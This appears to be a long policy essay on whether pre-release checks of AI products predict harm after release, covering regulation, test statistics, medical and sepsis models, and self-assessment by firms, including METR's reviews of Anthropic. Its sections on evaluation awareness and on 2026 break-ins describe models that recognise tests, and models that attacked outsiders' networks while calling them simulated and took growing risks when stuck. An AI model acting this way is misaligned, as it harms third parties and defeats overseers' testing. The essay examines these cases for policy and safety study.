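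The burden on small firms is easier to establish, since much of the cost is fixed. A €300,000 quality system costs 3 per cent of annual turnover for a firm with a turnover of €10 million, but a negligible share of Microsoft's. Strict checks can therefore protect large companies from competitors. But liability is also hard on small firms, because one lost case can put them out of business.

Delay may matter more than fees. The FDA aims to decide on 510(k) submissions for medical devices in an average of 112 days, including the time developers take to answer questions. In the EU, certifying a device commonly takes 13 to 18 months. Anthropic released a public model 63 days after its restricted one, so a reviewer working at either speed might approve a product whose underlying model the developer had already replaced.

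About 800 emergencies would arrive at the emergency department during a 112-day wait. If the hospital is right, the chatbot would cut missed emergencies from two in a hundred to one, so waiting would mean eight more missed patients. But if the nurses come to trust the chatbot too much, the figure would rise to three in a hundred, and waiting would spare eight patients. Each side in this debate tends to count only one of these groups. The four-week trial would not settle the matter, because it hides the ratings from the nurses and so cannot test how they react to them. The second stage could test this with a doctor there to catch mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer staged release for products like this one.

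### Britain's refusal of compulsory testing

Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that independent testing of frontier models before release should not become a legal duty. He feared that Britain would lose access to the best models if it made such testing compulsory, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Officials also worry that the AI Security Institute could lose the early access that American companies now give it voluntarily if a new regulator were created.

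Reynolds said that the most advanced models come first from the United States and later from China, so no country could legislate for them alone. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reynolds wanted to focus on preparedness, work with other countries, and build up British AI firms. The government plans to seek common international safeguards when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

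He refused a day after Blaise Metreweli, head of the intelligence service MI6, called for developers to let independent researchers test advanced models before selling them. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She also contrasted the more than £2 trillion the world spends on AI each year with the £80 million the AI Security Institute receives.

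Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee had made the case more fully in November, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised the institute but pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee listed the lack of a power to restrict or halt a release among ten gaps in British policy.

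Reynolds was talking about Britain's bargaining position, and his argument would apply however good or bad the test was. The danger he described is real. Apple kept its main AI features off European iPhones for several months after their American launch, citing EU competition rules. But those features did arrive, and a company that already lets the institute test its models voluntarily would be giving up a large market just to avoid being required to do so. Withdrawing would be especially awkward for OpenAI, which asked Congress for compulsory rules with independent assessment. A British law that required only access for testers would probably carry little risk of driving companies away. A power to block releases would carry more risk, and companies might reasonably wait to see how ministers used it.

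### Releases that cannot be recalled

Releasing a product in stages depends on being able to withdraw or change it after release. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and add a classifier because people used the model through services run by the company or its partners. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot retrieve the copies.

In 2023 Meta tried a restricted release of its LLaMA model, sending the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. Within about a week somebody had posted them online. Meta requested takedowns but could not remove the copies people had already made, so the first stage became a general release that Meta had not decided on.

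Users can also remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Tech Policy Press described how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer. An assessor can remove the safeguards first and test what the model can do without them. Some people conclude that testing such models is pointless because criminals will use a different version from the one that passed, but that objection holds only if assessors test just the safeguards.

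Few people who worry about this want to ban open models, which let small firms and universities study and adapt AI without a large company's permission. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers release advanced models more or less openly depending on how safe they can show the models to be. In 2024 the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications, recommended criteria for deciding which models need testing before their weights become widely available. The White House plan of August 2026 would instead exempt cheaper open models from review.

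A developer could still release an open model in stages by offering it through its own servers for some months before publishing the weights. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2, publishing four downloadable versions and starting with the weakest. Staging gives the developer time to find ordinary faults and common kinds of misuse. It is less useful against somebody who wants to make a weapon, because that person can wait for the download.

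## Do checks before release predict what happens afterwards?

Everyone who wants an AI product examined before release assumes that the result helps predict what will happen later. An outside approver does good only if the products it refuses would have caused more harm than the ones it passes. A developer's safety case needs test results that still hold in the setting it describes. A deployer that tests a system on its own files assumes that local results predict better than the developer's. An ethics committee has to use a written plan to predict harm, which is probably the hardest of these predictions. Training depends on prediction less directly, but teachers can warn nurses only about faults that somebody has already found.

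Supporters of staged release expect checks before release to be poor predictors of what happens afterwards. But these supporters also make a prediction when they take four weeks without problems on one hospital ward to show that the next ward will be safe.

### What a clean test result can show

Suppose a system passes n tests without failing, and the tests are independent of each other and typical of real use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n passes is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three and treat 3/n as an upper limit with 95 per cent confidence.

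After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a service used ten million times a day would fail 30,000 times a day. The same test results are also consistent with a service that never fails.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible | Failures a day at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
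| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The last row amounts to only three days of ordinary use, so the public will soon have tried the product more often than its developer did. Thirty thousand failures a day hardly matter if they are clumsy sentences, but they matter a great deal if they are missed heart attacks. The developer cannot run enough tests to rule out that many failures.

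Self-driving cars have the same problem. Lin and colleagues note that a fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in severe outcomes. Crashes in the United States kill roughly one person per 80 million miles driven, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than average.

Tests are also rarely a fair sample of use, because testers write the questions they can think of. Suppose 2 per cent of the service's users write in Turkish, the system fails half of those requests, and none of the 1,000 tests is in Turkish. The system passes every test and then fails 100,000 times a day, more than three times the supposed limit. People also change their habits once a product exists, as the triage nurses might. Somebody trying to get round a safeguard will keep trying until one attempt works, so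 a low average failure rate does not stop them. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, since testers often pick difficult cases on purpose.

### Recalls of medical devices

Medicine has the best records of what happened to AI products after approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA against the agency's recall database. By November 2024, 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent) had been recalled, several more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors of diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an older one.

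In the same study, devices whose public FDA summaries mentioned no clinical validation, meaning a test on patients or on their past records, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent range 1.6 to 4.7). That figure is adjusted for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. This is fairly good evidence that clinical testing catches faults, or discourages companies from selling faulty products, in a way that a comparison with an older device does not.

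This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because companies that test carefully may also build carefully, and a summary can omit a test that took place. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. The researchers suggest that investors press these companies to launch quickly, but they may simply sell to more hospitals, which then report more faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the figures.

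The size of the effect is uncertain too. Among 903 AI devices that the FDA authorised up to August 2024, those with no information about clinical studies had about 1.4 times the recall rate of those with published studies. The plausible range for this ratio is 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

Recalls also miss any fault that nobody noticed, so some of the 94 per cent of devices without a recall may be faulty too.

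### Sepsis warnings in different hospitals

Epic's software holds the patient records of many American hospitals. The company also supplies a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually score such models by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis as riskier than one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

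Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. In 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the usual alarm setting, it caught 33 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of its alarms were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in two emergency departments in Houston, cites these figures as a reason to test the model in other places.

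Epic has since released a better second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large health systems, where the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The model still raised many false alarms, and its performance varied so much between institutions that the researchers advised each hospital to do its own validation.

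The result also depends on what researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the second version scored 0.86 when researchers judged it once per hospital stay. When they judged each estimate it made during the stay, it scored 0.62 and gave about 24 false alerts for each true one. A developer could honestly publish either score, but the lower one better reflects how nurses experience the alarm.

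This evidence favours the view that the organisation using a system should assess it. Hospital staff could discover that the first version worked poorly in Michigan by running it on patients there and counting the results, without having to foresee any unusual problem.

### One answer or sixteen

Testing a system only once on each question can also miss how inconsistent it is. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and the researchers put each question to 18 models six times.

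The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. On that measure, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries to 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

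Much of this follows from simple probability. A model that made errors at random 3 per cent of the time would get sixteen right answers in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The best models do better than that because their errors are concentrated in certain questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, which any test that included them would reveal. The other half came from questions that it sometimes got right. If a model answers a question correctly five times in six, testing it once will miss the problem 83 per cent of the time.

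When one of the twelve best models failed any of the four wordings of a question, in most cases it had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Passing a question is therefore only modest evidence that a model will pass nearly the same question in other words.

These rates do not describe everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8 per cent of the original versions correctly. The single-try figure still gives the average error if every user asks once. The stricter figure matters when a job has many steps, or when two patients with the same symptoms should get the same level of urgency. A developer can check for inconsistent answers with little extra work by repeating and rewording the questions it already has.

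### Novices in a real laboratory

Some of the most important tests before release are meant to predict what people will do with a model's help. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That raised the fear that a model could guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work, although answering questions about an experiment is a different skill from doing one.

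Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models (77 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resembled the steps of producing a virus. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

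Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. They had overestimated both how many beginners would succeed and how much AI would help them.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and its result does not show that AI was useless. Of the 22 intermediate steps, 21 were reached by more of the AI group, and a combined analysis suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for those models, but a modest one is quite plausible. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching it than after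 reading about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the range of respondents' forecasts of biological risk narrowed noticeably after they saw the wet lab result and one another's estimates.

The trial's results were also soon out of date. Two new models came out during the eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended. METR notes that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. A developer that has to decide next month will use the question set, although the trial comes much closer to measuring what the developer wants to know.

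### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI model might do something similar without anyone having programmed it to. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It makes a test less reliable as a predictor of behaviour after release only if the model also behaves differently as a result, so researchers try to measure the ability and the behaviour separately.

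The simplest way to find out whether models can tell tests from real use is to ask them. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models under test and 333 of models in real use, such as programming sessions and ordinary chats, and asked 12 models which records were tests. The AUC, here the chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real session, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Those models are already several releases old, so current ones can probably do better.

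Part of the score may reflect writing style. Every model that judged the records tended to rate sessions written by Claude models as more like real use, whatever the task, and which model wrote a session explained about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings of real sessions. The researchers corrected for this. They also warn that asking a model about tests can prompt it to consider them, so the scores measure whether it can recognise a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility during a task.

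To see whether models suspect they are being tested, testers look for models that raise the subject themselves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the AI Security Institute had models act as research assistants inside an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. When it reasoned before answering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned in 36.3 per cent of cases that it might be in a test, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. The testers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tried, but cautioned that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident nobody would catch it.

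Developers can also find signs in a model's internal activity that it is treating a task as a possible test, even when its output doesn't mention this. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites one measurement in which these signs appeared in about 26 per cent of problems from a standard programming test and 16 per cent of a test for destructive coding, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude. The gap is large even for the programming test, where there is little reason to hide anything.

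Some evidence suggests that awareness affects behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by strengthening or weakening the internal signals associated with awareness. How much this distorts an ordinary safety test is still unknown.

More realistic tests can help. Souly and colleagues took real programming tasks from their own staff's use of Claude and ran them again in a simulated workplace. The best model could tell the simulation from the original only 62 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. But the same models still identified the sabotage scenarios as tests. This may be unavoidable, because a model rarely gets a chance to sabotage its own successor in ordinary work, so the opportunity itself suggests a test. Tests for the gravest risks are therefore the hardest to make realistic.

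### Break-ins during testing

In 2026, several models attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Some of them did harm while their output kept describing the situation as only a test. This is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that models will behave better when they detect a test.

Anthropic examined four such incidents in an assessment it published in September. In each, the test's instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected, and the model broke into outsiders' systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the exercise allowed the attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible, but another set-up fault prevented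 it from stopping.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models mistook real targets for simulated ones. By September, the company thought that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so a mistaken belief was at most part of the cause.

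Anthropic admits that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." The incidents happened during a kind of test that the company regularly runs before release, so the evidence was in its own records, and more testing would not have helped much if nobody read the results. The company found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records in July. The fourth happened in January but came to light only in August.

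One earlier result could have been a weak warning. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra practice in accepting that a task could not be done. The version without the extra practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the practice a mistake.

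OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a larger case. Models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face in July and also entered part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have no known solution. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the models discussed with each other on an improvised message board. When models got stuck, they searched for answers elsewhere and took growing risks to get them.

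The message board also makes the rule of three less reliable, because the rule assumes that runs are independent and these models used the board to share discoveries across runs. A thousand connected runs may be closer to one experiment than to a thousand. A test of one model working alone is also a poor guide to what many could do together.

All the models in these incidents ran without some of the safeguards used in the products customers buy, because the testers wanted to see what the models could do. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. These tests probably exaggerate what an ordinary customer would see, but they are a fair warning about a stolen model or one that staff use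 internally with few restrictions.

Tests run by outside bodies have also gone wrong, so moving a test to an independent body does not make it safe. OpenAI reported that an error at Irregular, one of its testing partners, had let models reach the public internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case at the AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

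After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated versions of them. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs of one scenario. Two newer models did so in about a third of runs, but only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. They might behave well in reality, or they might convince themselves that real surroundings are fake, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulation predicts real behaviour.

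### Which checks predict best

A check predicts well when it measures a common failure, in the place where the product will be used, on a product that will not change. A hospital that runs a sepsis model on its own patients for a month can predict fairly accurately how many alarms it will get the next month. The developer's figures from other hospitals are less reliable, and similarity to an older device is less reliable still. A model's scores on expert questions have been poor predictors of how well beginners can do hands-on tasks with the model's help. Tests of whether a model will behave well in rare and tempting situations have the least support, because the model may recognise the tests and testers have to guess which situations will arise.

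A failure found before release is much better evidence than a pass. One harmful answer proves that the system can give it, even if the test was unrealistic. This makes tests more useful for finding faults than for certifying that none remain.

Regulators could learn more from records they already hold. China's internet regulator has the test scores for hundreds of chatbots. If the tests predict anything, services that passed easily should have caused fewer problems after release than those that barely passed. Outsiders can't check this without the scores, but the regulator could in a few weeks.

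In a proper study, assessors would forecast how often each of perhaps a hundred products would fail in particular ways per 10,000 uses, and seal the forecasts before release. Six months later, reviewers who had not seen the forecasts would grade 10,000 randomly chosen real uses of each product, with the users' permission. To find out whether refused products are really worse, the study should also include some that narrowly failed their assessment, with a person checking every output.

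Such a study would show which tests predict common failures, and whether outside assessors, developers or deployers forecast them best. It could not do this for the rarest failures, because a product with no failures in 10,000 graded uses could still fail in 0.03 per cent of cases, which is 3,000 failures a day if it is used ten million times a day. To study rare failures, companies would have to pool their records of near misses, as airlines do, and count them.

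## Can a firm be trusted to assess its own product?

Whoever assesses a product chooses the test cases, decides when to stop testing and words the result. The developer knows the product best but loses money if the result is bad, and it can use these choices to mislead people without reporting any false numbers.

Suppose the developer of the triage chatbot has five separate sets of past patients, and a chatbot that isn't good enough has a 20 per cent chance of passing on any one of them. If the developer tests it on all five and publishes only the best result, the bad chatbot passes 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^5). The engineers may not think of this as cheating, since they can usually find a reason to call the other four sets unsuitable.

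Supporters of self-assessment can reply that only the firm knows the other four sets exist. An outsider might run one test, badly, and miss a fault that any of the firm's engineers could have pointed out. A good assessment therefore depends on whether the assessor can learn what the firm knows without coming to share its interest in the result.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires employers that rely on software to score or rank job applicants to have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the software. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the software, and must have no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor.

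The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software puts forward 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 as long as it posts the number, although rejected applicants might then cite it in court.

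An employer with a bad ratio may therefore prefer to post nothing and risk a fine. The fine is $500 for a first breach and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Each day of use counts as a separate breach, so the fines could add up, but only if the city notices.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers for the audit reports and notices to applicants that the law requires from those using certain hiring software. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5 per cent of the employers had posted an audit. Some of the rest probably didn't use such software, and others may have decided that the law did not apply to them. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer first decides whether its software does.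 A company whose recruiters glance at each application after reading the score can say that it is exempt. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

Later studies were not much more encouraging. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found only 116 public audits from the law's first sixteen months, and even those were hard to find. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime, partly because it leaves key terms unclear.

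In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential breaches, whereas the city's consumer department had found one. He called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a newsletter that the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted, he explained that the department had the most trouble when an employer disclosed nothing. Many applicants couldn't help because they did not know software had screened them.

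Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of his recommendations. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it would not change who picks the auditor. None of these studies could show whether the existing audits are honest, because nobody repeated those audits.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

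Economists have repeated audits in another field, and the results were bad. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute have to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Until 2009, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement and published the results in 2013.

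They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent a second team to some factories to take the same readings again.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the second team's.

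Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely pass a factory. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported honestly only under the new one, so the false reports can't be explained simply by the old system attracting dishonest people.

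The factories with the reformed audits also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

This experiment is the best evidence on whether an assessor can work for the firm it assesses, because the researchers assigned the factories at random and knew the true readings. It doesn't show which change mattered most, since they introduced nearly all the changes together. An auditor who knows that someone may repeat the measurement has a reason to be honest even if the factory is paying.

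I see few obstacles to the same reform for AI hiring software. The city would collect the fee, choose the auditor at random and have somebody recalculate a sample of the ratios.

There are many employers and auditors, and an impact ratio is simple to calculate, but frontier models are harder to assess. Only a few organisations can test them well, so choosing a tester at random would mean little. Two competent teams can also disagree about how dangerous a model is in a way they could not about smoke. Testers could still be paid from a common pool, and a second team could still check their work.

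The trial also had a regulator that could close a factory. New York's law imposes no consequence for a bad ratio, so making audits more honest might change the published numbers without changing the software.

### Promises by frontier developers

Frontier developers have mostly assessed themselves against promises they wrote or negotiated. Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House between 2023 and 2024, including commitments to test models before release, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models can do. In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

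These scores probably understate what the companies did. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero, even though there are good reasons to keep security measures secret. The scores are still a fair measure of how far the public can rely on the companies' promises, because a promise that nobody outside can check gives the public little assurance.

A company can also keep a promise late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Until then, people used the model without any warnings the card might have given them. A company can also change its promise, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it added a clause to its main safety policy that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without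 comparable safeguards. The clause is understandable given the competition, but it makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Published scores can only cover what companies disclose. But METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has been able to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately.

The comparison concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for this in the company's safety policy. Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was going twice as fast, according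 to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used one of the private report's leading indicators to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

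The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the company reassured the public while keeping its uncertainty in the private version, and 2 was the number at which its own policy required it to take notice. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

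METR (2026) had already judged in May that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

METR could make the August comparison only because of its access to Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence behind this conclusion. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, and the redaction might even be good for safety, but readers now have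 to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR disclosed about its independence from Anthropic. METR took no money from the company but accepted free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

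Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although it did not remove anything. Under an arrangement announced in October, six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can publish their conclusions without a veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, as *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports.

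Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave.

The November reviews, which came after Gyges wrote, count against his unqualified no, because METR told the public something that its host, Anthropic, had played down. But his point about authority still stands. METR could say it because Anthropic had agreed in advance to let it, and a company with more to hide would not have agreed.

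### The Boeing 737 MAX

In American aviation, the law allows a firm's own employees to do much of the assessment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers appoint and pay staff to check designs, but these staff are supposed to act for the FAA.

On the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The aircraft's new MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. Late in development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at each activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA engineers did not know this when they approved the aircraft. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and 346 people died.

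A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, in a simulator in 2012. The pilot considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

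Delegation does not always fail. The FAA has relied on it for decades, during which flying became very safe. But aviation also has investigators who examine every crash and publish the causes, and a regulator that can ground a fleet. Even with these safeguards, Boeing's representatives did not get the crucial facts to the people who needed them. An AI developer's safety staff have less protection and usually no duty to anyone outside the company.

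In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers but tightened the rules. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer appoints to do this work, and it can fine a company that interferes with them. These rules are a useful model for AI developers' internal reviewers, some of whom can already object to a training run but depend on the developer for their jobs.

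### What insiders know and what companies disclose

The best argument for self-assessment is that outside assessment may be worse. After the MAX crashes, the FAA's acting head told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even then, the new inspectors would have had to learn the aircraft from Boeing's engineers. The knowledge gap is wider in AI because the product changes every few months. The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case saw no hazard analyses, and there may not have been any. METR had far better access but still needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what the numbers meant.

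Firms also sometimes report against their own interest. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. It also revealed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on about 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outside tester using the public product would have missed this gap, because the filters were working there.

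Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind because the company revealed so much more than it had to. He adds that this holds only if the company is not leaving out the worst. Readers cannot check whether it is, and the August report did leave something out, although it was hardly the worst.

Voluntary disclosure is also easy to withdraw. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large developers out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in 2025. The researchers had changed the questions and the list of companies, which may explain part of the fall. But the 2025 scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, and a system that held firms to account would not leave so wide a gap.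 Companies that disclose a lot draw criticism for what they reveal, and few customers will ever see the low score a company gets for disclosing little.

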